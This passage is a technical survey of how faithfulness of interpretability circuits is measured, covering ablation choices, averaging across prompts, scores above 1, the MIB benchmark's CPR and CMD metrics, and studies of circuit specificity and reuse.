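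The KL divergence also causes numerical problems when researchers use it to score single edges. Most edges barely affect the output, so their scores are close to zero and rounding errors can be larger than the scores themselves. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) checked a widely used type of edge score on IOI in GPT-2 small. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, 19.3% of the scores were either negative, which is mathematically impossible, or off by more than 10%. With the 16-bit format FP16, 81.4% were. The 32-bit errors did not change which edges made up the top 1,000, so they matter more for measuring small effects than for choosing a circuit. A different calculation from the same logits avoided these errors.

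### Averaging over prompts

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, a circuit's is 2 and 1, and the baseline is 0. There are two ways to combine the prompts:

mean of ratios = (2/4 + 1/0.5) / 2 = (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25

ratio of means = (2 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) = 0.67

The first result suggests that the circuit overstates the behaviour by a quarter, and the second suggests that it misses a third. The mean of ratios gives every prompt equal weight, including those on which the model has almost no preference. The full model's score on those prompts is close to zero, so a tiny absolute error greatly distorts the ratio. The ratio of means gives more weight to prompts with a strong preference and is much more stable.

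Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% faithfulness score for the IOI circuit as a ratio of means. Miller and colleagues recalculated it as a mean of ratios and got a substantially higher figure. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

The ratio of means hides variation between prompts. A circuit that scores 0 on half of the prompts and twice the model's score on the other half can get a perfect 1. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit that is faithful on average misrepresents the model on many prompts. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

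*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports circuits with a faithfulness of 1 on three standard tasks, with fewer attention heads than earlier methods needed. The paper describes these circuits as perfectly replicating the model's behaviour, but this follows only if the score is also close to 1 on individual prompts.

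### Scores above 1

A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out units that lower the target. If three units contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a logit difference of 4, a circuit with the first two has a faithfulness of 5/4 = 1.25. *Circuit Condensation* explains that its scores can exceed 1 because replacing the units outside the circuit with corrupted values can remove pathways that favour a wrong answer. A similar effect may have helped the AlexNet category circuits that beat the full network.

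Scores can go far above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) built circuits of SAE features for sentences that are ambiguous partway through. One circuit in Pythia-70M had a faithfulness of 3.48. Lowering the threshold added more features and moved faithfulness slowly towards 1, with some reversals. The small circuit therefore seems to have lacked features that reduce the preference in the full model.

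Layer normalisation can also raise a score above 1, even if the missing units have no direct effect on the target. Before each attention or MLP layer, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. In simplified form, it divides the vector by its length. Suppose the circuit writes 3 in the direction the target depends on, and the other units write 4 in a perpendicular direction. The vector's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the normalised value in the target direction is 3/5 = 0.6. If zero ablation removes the other units, the length falls to 3 and the value rises to 3/3 = 1. Faithfulness is then 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, although the circuit's output has not changed.

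Researchers can prevent this by freezing the divisor at its value in the full model, here 5, which brings faithfulness back to 1. But the frozen divisor depends on units outside the circuit, so the test no longer measures what the circuit can do without them. Researchers have varied this choice in weight-sparse transformers, as described below. If researchers don't report whether they froze the divisor, readers can't tell how much that choice affected the score.

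Whether a faithfulness score above 1 is a fault depends on the circuit's purpose. Someone who wants a small network that does a task well may welcome a score of 1.5. But if the circuit is meant to describe the model, a score of 1.5 is as far off as 0.5, and the distance |1 − faithfulness| is 0.5 for both.

### Scores for internal activations

When the target was an internal activation, Hamblin and colleagues used either the absolute correlation or the normalised difference (the average absolute change divided by the original mean). Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu applied the ordinary faithfulness formula to the recovered coordinate.

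The table shows the measures for an activation with values 10, 8, 2 and 0 on four inputs. The corrupted value is 0, and the recovered coordinate is a ratio of means. The last column treats the activation as the score of an SAE feature with a threshold of 1.5, so the feature is active on the first three inputs in the full model.

| Circuit's values | Absolute correlation | Normalised difference | Recovered coordinate | Inputs on which the feature is active |
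|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | none |
| 15, 13, 7, 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | all four |
| 0, 2, 8, 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | the last three |

The first circuit has a perfect correlation because it preserves the proportions between inputs, but it loses 90% of the activation and the feature never fires. The second adds 5 to every value, which also doesn't change the correlation, but the feature is always on.

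In the third circuit, the activation is highest where it should be lowest. The correlation is −1, so taking the absolute value gives a perfect score despite the reversal. The recovered coordinate is perfect too, because the average is still 5. Only the normalised difference shows the error. It would be the safest single measure for a feature with a threshold, although it can't show whether an error moves a value across the threshold. To check that, researchers have to compare the inputs on which the feature is active.

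None of these measures covers the rest of the activation vector. Suppose a layer's activation is (3, 4), the target is the first coordinate, and the circuit produces (3, 0). The target is right, but a later unit that uses the second coordinate receives 0 instead of 4. After layer normalisation, as in the example above, the first coordinate would also be 1 instead of 0.6, so even a unit that uses only the target would get the wrong value.

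Researchers therefore also need to test how a preserved activation affects later computation. They can copy the circuit's value for the target into an otherwise normal run of the full model and measure the change in the output. Andrade and Konkle did this for category units, and Fillingham and colleagues did it for a whole layer of SAE features. This test shows whether the circuit's errors in the target affect the output. Testing the circuit's other errors would require copying the entire activation vector.

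### What the test removes

Miller and colleagues tested the hand-made IOI circuit again and changed one choice at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | substantially higher |
| Use values from corrupted prompts instead of means | lower |
| Let the circuit's heads work at every token position | lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the means | higher |
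| Test only prompts that begin with the repeated name | higher |

The difference between corrupted values and means was statistically significant when they ablated heads, but not when they ablated edges.

A test that keeps the circuit's 26 heads also keeps all the connections among them, including any missing from the researchers' explanation. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of specific edges and token positions, but they obtained the 87% score by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues tested edges at the specified positions, which best matches that description, the median score was well over 100%. They conclude that a circuit defined by edges should be tested on edges, and at specific positions if its definition includes them.

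The direction of the test also matters. Researchers can run the model on the clean input and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run it on the corrupted input and restore the clean values of the circuit's units. Both tests are meant to show that the circuit is enough to reproduce the model's behavior. The second is less strict because the restored values can spread through connections outside the circuit.

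Some tests also leave units on without counting them toward the circuit's size. The study with the score of 3.48 did this for all embedding features and all first-layer features in its Pythia-70M circuits. Circuit sizes and faithfulness scores from two studies are comparable only if both studies left the same uncounted units on.

The choice of ablation value can change which edges a circuit must include. Miller and colleagues showed this on a small transformer, built with Tracr, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x" at each position in a text. One edge carries the position of each character. Every input has the same positions, so replacing the edge's value with one from another input changes nothing, and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the circuit must include the edge.

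An earlier comparison counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, but all three search methods it tested replaced values with those from other inputs, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same ablation as the search, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

Yu and colleagues argue that zero ablation is the strictest test because means and corrupted values can retain traces of the original input. In their test, IOI circuits that earlier researchers had found by patching performed close to chance. This is consistent with the 87% under mean ablation, where the rest of the model still supplies the information that the next word should be a name and the circuit only has to choose which name. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to do both. A low score therefore shows that the circuit can't do the whole task alone, but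 it may still correctly explain the choice of name.

### Filling in the missing features

Cluster resampling makes the ablated units depend on the circuit itself. Researchers building an SAE-based debugger tried it in a language model with only 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. To ablate all the features outside a circuit at one token, they

1. recorded the values of the circuit's features at that token;
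2. searched stored activations for other tokens with similar values of those features;
3. gave the ablated features the values they had at one of those tokens;
4. repeated this with several tokens and averaged the results.

For one short input, this method gave a circuit of 20 features with a KL divergence of 0.20 per layer. Zero ablation needed 59 features to reach 0.18. Ordinary resampling, which takes values from random tokens, never reached the target of 0.25.

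The gain comes from correlations between features. If a feature for the word "my" nearly always occurs with a feature for the letter "y", a circuit that contains the first can leave out the second, because the similar tokens will supply it. The score then measures whether the circuit's features are enough to *predict* the others. The model may still need the omitted features to produce its output, so the circuit sizes of 20 features under cluster resampling and 59 under zero ablation don't measure the same thing. The test was also lenient. The researchers ablated one layer at a time and restored the original activations before testing the next, so errors could not accumulate, and they compared the methods only on three-token texts.

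### One number for all circuit sizes

A method that ranks units gives a circuit at every size, and comparing two methods at a single size can be misleading. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, therefore summarises the whole curve of faithfulness against circuit size. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share *k* of the model's edges, its two scores are

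CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*k*) d*k*

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. MIB estimates both from circuits that keep between 0.1% and 50% of the edges, on IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions in four language models. It measures performance by the logit difference and replaces ablated activations with values from corrupted inputs.

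In MIB's first results, gradient-based attribution and learned masks did better than other approaches. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported a later competition on MIB's private test data. These are some of the results for IOI in GPT-2 small:

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with mean values | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| EAP with corrupted values | 1.20 | 0.03 |
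| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Edge selection with stable signs | 1.89 | 0.02 |
| Combination of three EAP variants and Edge Pruning | 2.43 | 0.03 |

The first two rows show the same effect as the Tracr example. Both use EAP, but the one that estimated the effect of replacing values with means did much worse when the test used corrupted values.

The method in the fourth row drops edges whose scores change sign between samples of the data, then fills a fixed part of the circuit with the edges with the highest positive scores. It had some of the best CMD scores in the competition. The combination in the last row had the best CPR on this task, but the last four methods are practically tied on CMD.

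CPR can exceed 1 only if some of the circuits overshoot, so most of the differences in the CPR column come from overshoot. A method's CPR and CMD also can't describe the same circuits. If they did, a CPR of 2.43 would imply a CMD of at least 1.43, because the average distance from 1 is at least as large as the distance of the average from 1. The circuits probably differ because researchers rank edges by signed score for CPR, which leaves out edges that lower the target, and by absolute score for CMD.

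### The leaderboard and overshoot

In *Matryoshka attribution* (MAttr), Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train one mask for all circuit sizes at once. At each step, they choose a random circuit size, keep roughly that many of the highest-ranked units, and adjust the ranking to raise the logit difference. In September 2026, MAttr was first on MIB's official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next method. A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the logit difference in favor of the right answer was more than five times as large in the circuits as in the full model.

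*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) checks how much of MAttr's lead comes from overshoot, using circuits of attention heads, MLPs and the model's input. It compares MAttr with the paper's own method, JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of units do the most damage when ablated together. Over MIB's twelve combinations of model and task, MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. Its average CMD was about 0.92, compared with about 0.24 for JuntaLearner. A random ranking gets about 0.75, so by this measure MAttr's circuits resemble the full model less than random ones do. This follows from MAttr's training, which rewards a higher logit difference even after the circuit has passed the full model's.

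Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of CPR and name a second one. The area counts every percentage point of circuit size equally, so circuits with at most 1% of the units make up only 1% of the score, while those with more than half make up 50%. A random ranking gets about 0.25 merely because faithfulness must reach 1 once the circuit contains every unit. They also write MIB's faithfulness as an average of per-example ratios, which would make it sensitive to prompts on which the full model has almost no preference.

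Their alternative, compactness, measures how often the circuit prefers the right answer and averages this over sizes on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. On this score, MAttr was ahead of integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and slightly behind for others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also use a logarithmic scale but average faithfulness, counting any value above 1 as 1. They give an example of two curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One rises from the smallest circuits onwards, while the other stays at zero until about 1% of the units and then overshoots:

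| Summary | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Capped score on a logarithmic scale | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The late curve scores better on both CPR and CMD, although the early one is far better for anyone who wants a small circuit. On MIB, MAttr has a better capped faithfulness score than JuntaLearner, so it finds useful units early. But neither logarithmic score penalises overshoot, and a circuit with a faithfulness of 3 scores as well as one with a faithfulness of 1, so both scores are best reported with CMD.

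CMD has critics too. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that it punishes methods for finding units with strong negative effects. Suppose four units contribute 3, −2, 1.5 and 1.5 to a logit difference of 4, and a method adds them one at a time:

| Order | Faithfulness after each unit | Average (CPR) | Average distance from 1 (CMD) |
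|---|---|---|---|
| By absolute size: 3, −2, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.63, 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| By signed size: 3, 1.5, 1.5, −2 | 0.75, 1.13, 1.5, 1 | 1.09 | 0.22 |

CMD gives a better score to the order that leaves the second most influential unit until last, so the objection is right about rankings. It is less convincing about circuits, because a circuit with only the first two units of the upper row has a faithfulness of 0.25 and does behave unlike the full model. CMD remains the better of MIB's two scores for judging whether circuits match the model. Arora and colleagues used it to compare RelP, the method from the neuron experiments, with MIB's original methods. RelP came first on three tasks in Llama 3.1 and second on the other two.

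No summary of faithfulness shows whether a circuit is specific to its task. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablate the circuit, measure the damage to its own task and subtract the average damage to other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, ablating attention heads ranked by signed EAP-IG scores disabled the target task about as well as any alternative in four of five cases. In three cases, however, the difference was negative, meaning that the ablation damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target task.

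MIB has a separate track for features, which tests whether changing a feature changes a chosen variable in the model's computation, such as the position of the right answer in a list. SAE features did no better on this track than the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector. This is evidence against SAE features as a way to isolate a variable chosen in advance, but the track doesn't measure the faithfulness of circuits built from many SAE features.

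## What a reported improvement means

Papers that introduce a circuit-finding method usually report that its circuits are more faithful than those of earlier methods. We can credit the method with the gain only if the rest of the comparison was equal:

| What must be equal | How a difference can create a gain |
|---|---|
| Target | A circuit can match the logit difference and still have a high KL divergence |
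| Units | Small units let a method drop part of a component that another method has to keep whole |
| Budget | A larger circuit usually scores higher |
| Ablation | Averages and corrupted values leave more information in the ablated units than zeros do |
| Error terms | One SAE error term can replace many features |
| Test inputs | Scores on the inputs used for the search may not hold on new ones |

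The budget also has to count everything the test leaves intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for edges in five Pythia models and tested the edges that all their search conditions found. Accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models when they kept only those edges, and from 0.51 to 0.99 when they kept every outgoing edge of the same components, as many studies do.

A gain should also be larger than the variation between repeated searches. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the search data, their circuits disagreed with the full model on an average of 44% of inputs. This error rate typically varied by roughly 5 percentage points, or about 12% of its mean. A 3-point gain measured on a single dataset could therefore be due to chance, unless the two methods were compared on many of the same resampled datasets.

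Even in a fair comparison, the gain can depend on the budget. Suppose four units contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a target of 10. Method A adds them in that order, and method B adds them in the order 3, 4, 1, 2:

| Units kept | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Method A does better with one or three units. With two or four, the methods tie because they have chosen the same units, and the order within a circuit doesn't matter. Area scores such as CPR and CMD average over these differences, so they don't show at which circuit sizes the methods differ. The size of the improvement also depends on the task. In Gemma 9B, learned masks did far better than integrated gradients on one task and only slightly better on another.

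### Fifty features against seventy-five

In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) compared, at five budgets, methods for pruning the features of cross-layer transcoders, which stand in for a model's MLPs. They wanted to prune before asking a language model to describe the remaining features, because each description and its evaluation cost about 2.35 cents and a transcoder can have half a million features.

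Their basic score, Feature Attribution Patching (FAP), applies attribution patching to everything a feature adds to later layers:

score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × Σ (feature's output direction at a layer · gradient at that layer)

If a feature's activation is 3 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted one, and the dot products at two later layers are 0.3 and −0.1, the feature's score is (3 − 1) × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues kept the *K* features with the largest absolute scores, counting the same feature at two token positions twice.

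FAP scores each feature separately, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. FAP-Synergy therefore re-ranks the features near the cutoff:

1. Pair each of these features with eight features that scored well above the cutoff.
2. For every pair, measure synergy, which is the effect of both features together minus the sum of their separate effects.
3. Take the median synergy, rescale it and set it to zero if it is negative.
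4. Add three times the result to the feature's rescaled FAP score, and rank the features again.

If two features restore 0.1 and 0.5 of the target separately but 0.8 together, their synergy is 0.2. In Llama-3.2-1B, this step rescued a feature for words that start with "J". The "J" feature had positive synergy with a later feature for given names, which suggests that the "J" feature helps the model recognise names like "Jacob".

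The table shows the average KL divergence from the original model on 2,000 IOI prompts, where lower is better. CLT-RelP is relevance patching adapted to transcoder features.

| Model | Method | *K* = 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| | FAP | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| | CLT-RelP | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
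| | Single-feature ablation | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | FAP-Synergy | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| | FAP | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| | CLT-RelP | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| | Single-feature ablation | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The main claim is that 50 features chosen by FAP-Synergy are as good as 75 chosen by a baseline. With 75 features, FAP reached a KL divergence of 1.22 in Llama and 0.81 in Gemma, and CLT-RelP reached 1.23 and 0.80, so the claim holds for these two baselines. But "a third fewer features" restates the difference at *K* = 50, where FAP-Synergy's KL divergence in Llama is 8% lower than FAP's. That difference is too large to be sampling error on 2,000 prompts, though it shrinks to 0.01 at *K* = 100.

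Chen and colleagues say the methods converge from about 400 features, and at that size they recommend FAP or CLT-RelP, which need less compute. On IOI, the two versions of FAP are already equally faithful at 200 features. Chen and colleagues focus on small budgets because people struggle to understand circuits of 400 or more features. But at *K* = 50, FAP-Synergy's faithfulness on the logit difference was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Gemma, so the claimed saving comes from comparing circuits that recover about a third of the behaviour. With 800 features, faithfulness was 0.76 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma.

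The size of an improvement also depends on the score and the baseline. At *K* = 50 in Llama, FAP and CLT-RelP have almost the same KL divergence, but FAP's faithfulness is 0.27 and CLT-RelP's is 0.15. In Gemma, single-feature ablation does as well as FAP-Synergy at *K* = 50, so FAP-Synergy's advantage there is speed. FAP-Synergy took about 24 hours on one GPU, compared with 200 hours for the ablations.

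Each prompt gets its own feature budget and its own circuit, which is scored on that same prompt, so these results don't show that 50 features explain IOI in general. With 100 features per prompt, Chen and colleagues selected about 4,400 different features in Llama across the whole dataset. Researchers need to describe each feature only once, so keeping a third fewer per prompt may reduce the work of describing them by less than a third.

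Circuits with equal scores may also differ in content. On a prompt about "Arthur and Ruby", FAP and FAP-Synergy both kept a feature for the "and" between two names at *K* = 100 but dropped it at *K* = 50.

### Why single-feature ablation stops helping

In the table, single-feature ablation is competitive at 50 features and barely improves as more are added. Chen and colleagues found that only about 185 features per prompt in Gemma and 255 in Llama had a nonzero effect when ablated one at a time, although thousands were active. The rest tied at zero, so the method could only choose among them at random.

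They attribute the zeros to redundancy, since other features can compensate for the loss of one, as in the earlier example *y* = min(1, *a*₁ + *a*₂). In a real network, compensation would rarely cancel an effect exactly, so rounding may have turned some very small effects into zeros. FAP could still rank these features because its gradients were rarely exactly zero. Gradients have no such advantage where the target is completely flat, as in the *min* example.

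### Edges, neurons and features are different sizes

Circuit sizes are hard to compare when they are counted in different units. An edge between two components carries a whole vector, while an SAE feature contributes one number times a fixed direction, and a single MLP block in Gemma-2-2B contains 9,216 neurons. A circuit of 200 edges is therefore not necessarily simpler than one of 2,000 neurons. Percentages have the same problem, since 1% of the edges and 1% of the neurons are different amounts of computation. Even the definition of a neuron can change the result by a factor of about 100, as the earlier comparison of neurons with SAE features showed.

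Researchers can compare two methods on the same kind of unit, or compare different kinds of unit by a shared measure, such as how long a person needs to understand the circuit.

The count can also determine the result when researchers compare two models. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether pruning makes a vision transformer's computation simpler. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights of DeiT-III, an image classifier, and finetuned the pruned model to recover accuracy. Since finetuning could also change the results, Zhang finetuned an unpruned copy for comparison.

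Zhang then used learned masks to find circuits for 100 image categories. The nodes were single activations or whole query, key and value vectors of attention heads, and each circuit was meant to reproduce the model's own decision about whether an image belonged to the category. Before comparing sizes, Zhang trimmed the circuits for each category until they agreed equally well with their models. Zhang also stopped layer normalisation from amplifying the remaining nodes, an effect described in the previous section.

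| | Original | Finetuned only | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 0.24 points larger than original | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| How well neurons separate categories | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |

Modularity here measures how much more cleanly the weights split into groups than shuffled weights do. Pruning 70% of the weights doubled modularity, and pruning 90% nearly quadrupled it, but the circuits had no fewer nodes. They had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but pruning had shrunk the whole model by roughly as much, and the circuits' share of the surviving weights rose slightly.

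In the last row, the 70% pruned model's neurons separate categories less well than the original's, but slightly better than those of the control model, which was finetuned without pruning and scored 0.773. Without the control, the drop from the original would look like an effect of pruning.

The order of the training images during the search also affected the difference in circuit size. On 20 categories, circuits in one of the 90% pruned models were 1.46 points larger than the original model's when Zhang shuffled the images, and 6.1 points larger when Zhang sorted them by category.

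These results don't contradict the roughly sixteenfold reduction that Gao and colleagues found in weight-sparse language models, because they counted edges rather than nodes and trained their models with sparse weights. Zhang suggests that sparse training can organise a computation differently, while pruning only removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised.

### Random circuits and circuits for other tasks

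A faithfulness score needs a baseline, and a common one is a random circuit of the same size. Zhang's circuits agreed with their models on 89% to 90% of test images, compared with at most 68% for random circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that each of their circuits did better than all 100 random ones they compared it with. But they did not require the random edges to connect, and a disconnected circuit is easy to outperform, so random connected circuits are a stricter baseline.

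Chen and colleagues needed about 4,000 randomly chosen active features to match 100 chosen by FAP. Since an average prompt activates only 4,188 features in Llama, a random selection has to include nearly all of them. This shows that FAP's ranking is far better than chance, but not that FAP is better than CLT-RelP, which scores almost the same at 100 features.

A circuit can beat random ones just by including parts that every task needs. To check for this, researchers can run the same method on an unrelated task and test the resulting circuit on the original one. Suppose that, when tested on agreement, the agreement circuit scores 0.8, an addition circuit scores 0.7 and a random circuit scores 0.05. Most of the 0.8 then comes from parts that the two tasks share.

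Li and Subramani ran the removal version of this test on six tasks in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included addition, Boolean logic, IOI and science questions. For each task, they

1. found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples, consisting of the top 10% of units;
2. combined the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits into a task circuit;
3. set the task circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples;
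4. repeated this with the circuits of the other five tasks.

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average loss when other tasks' circuits are ablated. With EAP-IG, the gap averaged only 0.7 percentage points for circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so ablating an unrelated task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own. For circuits of MLP neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. With RelP, the corresponding gaps were 5.4 and 26.8 points.

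The large units explain much of this difference. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 24 units. Its addition circuit consists almost entirely of MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 of these, so circuits for other tasks are almost certain to overlap with it. Li and Subramani also describe the random baseline as containing the same number of each kind of unit as the circuit, all from outside it, but too few MLP blocks are left for that.

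The choice of method affected the circuits of heads and MLP blocks more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task averaged only 0.23.

Zhang tested specificity by repairing a pruned model instead of ablating an intact one. After removing 70% of the weights without finetuning, Zhang restored the removed weights inside the original model's circuit for one category. Across all categories, this undid 93% of the drop in the log-probability of the right answer. Restoring the same number of weights from other categories' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. For American alligators, pruning had reduced accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%. This is good evidence that Zhang's circuits are specific to their categories, even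 though pruning did not make them simpler.

### Do circuits recur across examples?

A specific circuit may still not describe the task as a whole. Li and Subramani measured reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. The median over models and tasks was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks with EAP-IG but 3.9% for neurons. Most neurons selected for one example were therefore selected for fewer than half of the other examples.

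Their comparison of SAE features with neurons in Gemma-2-2B, described earlier, gave these figures:

| Unit | Number in the model | Reuse | Specificity gap, share of original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 234 | 91% to 100%, by task | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 425,984 | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Features were reused more than neurons, but the difference came mostly from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. A dictionary four times as large didn't raise reuse on any of the three tasks tested.

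On IOI, 256 features recurred in at least half of the examples, yet ablating them all left accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani ablated the top 10% of features for each example, the log-probability of the correct name fell by at least 12, making it over 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example. This fits the Gemma 9B finding that a circuit covering many names needs many features. But ablating the top 10% removed at least four times as many features as ablating the recurring ones, which probably accounts for some of the difference in damage.

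Low reuse means that a score averaged over separate circuits for each prompt, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, can't show that one small circuit explains the task. The individual circuits can still be faithful.

### Can different circuits be the same mechanism?

Two searches can return different circuits because the model uses different mechanisms or because several sets of edges can carry out the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task. Given a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model has to predict "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control with words from all four. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

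The circuits differed considerably, but mostly for reasons unrelated to word frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, and two from different bands had 0.366. The gap between these averages was statistically reliable in every model but never more than 0.032.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differing edges had different functions. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band the edges came from and by 0.733 on the others. Across models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. They call this phantom specialization because the circuits look specialised but their edges help with all words. In models above 70 million parameters, the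 edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

A test that never detects different mechanisms would give the same result, so a further experiment used small transformers trained on a task with two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

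However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, while circuits found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On subject-verb agreement, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Circuits also transferred broadly between frequency bands on that task, and their gains on other bands were 94% to 99% of the gain on the original band.

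The study also compared search methods on circuits of equal size. In models with at least 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC's. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to recover half of the accuracy. Since EAP had beaten ACDC at recovering hand-made circuits, the ranking of methods may depend on whether the score measures faithfulness or overlap with a known circuit.

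Méloux and colleagues are more cautious about interpreting variation between circuits. Even with unlimited data, several circuits might explain a behaviour equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. Circuits can also vary because the dataset is small or the gradient estimates are poor, and better methods could reduce that variation. Their experiments measure the total variation without separating these causes.

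Many of the circuits were also unfaithful. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven versions of the search produced circuits of 3 to 12 edges that disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs. Low overlap between such circuits is evidence that the searches are unreliable, but it can't show that the model has several good circuits for the task. The Pythia circuits are better evidence for that because they kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy in all but the smallest model.

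## When a faithful circuit is not the model's mechanism

A high faithfulness score means that a circuit's units are enough to produce the target when everything else is ablated. The intact model may still produce the target in a different way. Ablation changes the inputs to the remaining units, so during the test they may compute something they never compute in the full model.

Suppose a model copies its input *x*, which is 0 or 1, to its output *y*:

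*y* = *u* + *v*, with *u* = ReLU(*x* − *z*), *v* = *x*, and *z* = 1 on every input

The circuit in the table keeps only *u* and sets *z* and *v* to zero:

| *x* | *u* in the full model | *v* in the full model | *y* in the full model | *u* in the circuit | *y* in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit gives the right output on both inputs, so its faithfulness is 1. But in the full model, *u* is always zero and *v* alone produces the output. Mean ablation would have exposed the problem, because *z* would have stayed at 1 and *u* at 0. Ablating *u* in the full model would also have exposed it, because the output doesn't change.

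### Circuits that pruning creates

The search that Gao and colleagues used on weight-sparse transformers rewards low task loss and few units, so it could return circuits of this kind. A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 replication with small transformers trained on simple stories. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to choose "him" or "her" in a simplified version of IOI, and to end a sentence with a question mark or a period.

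The original result mostly held up. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model at the same task loss, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

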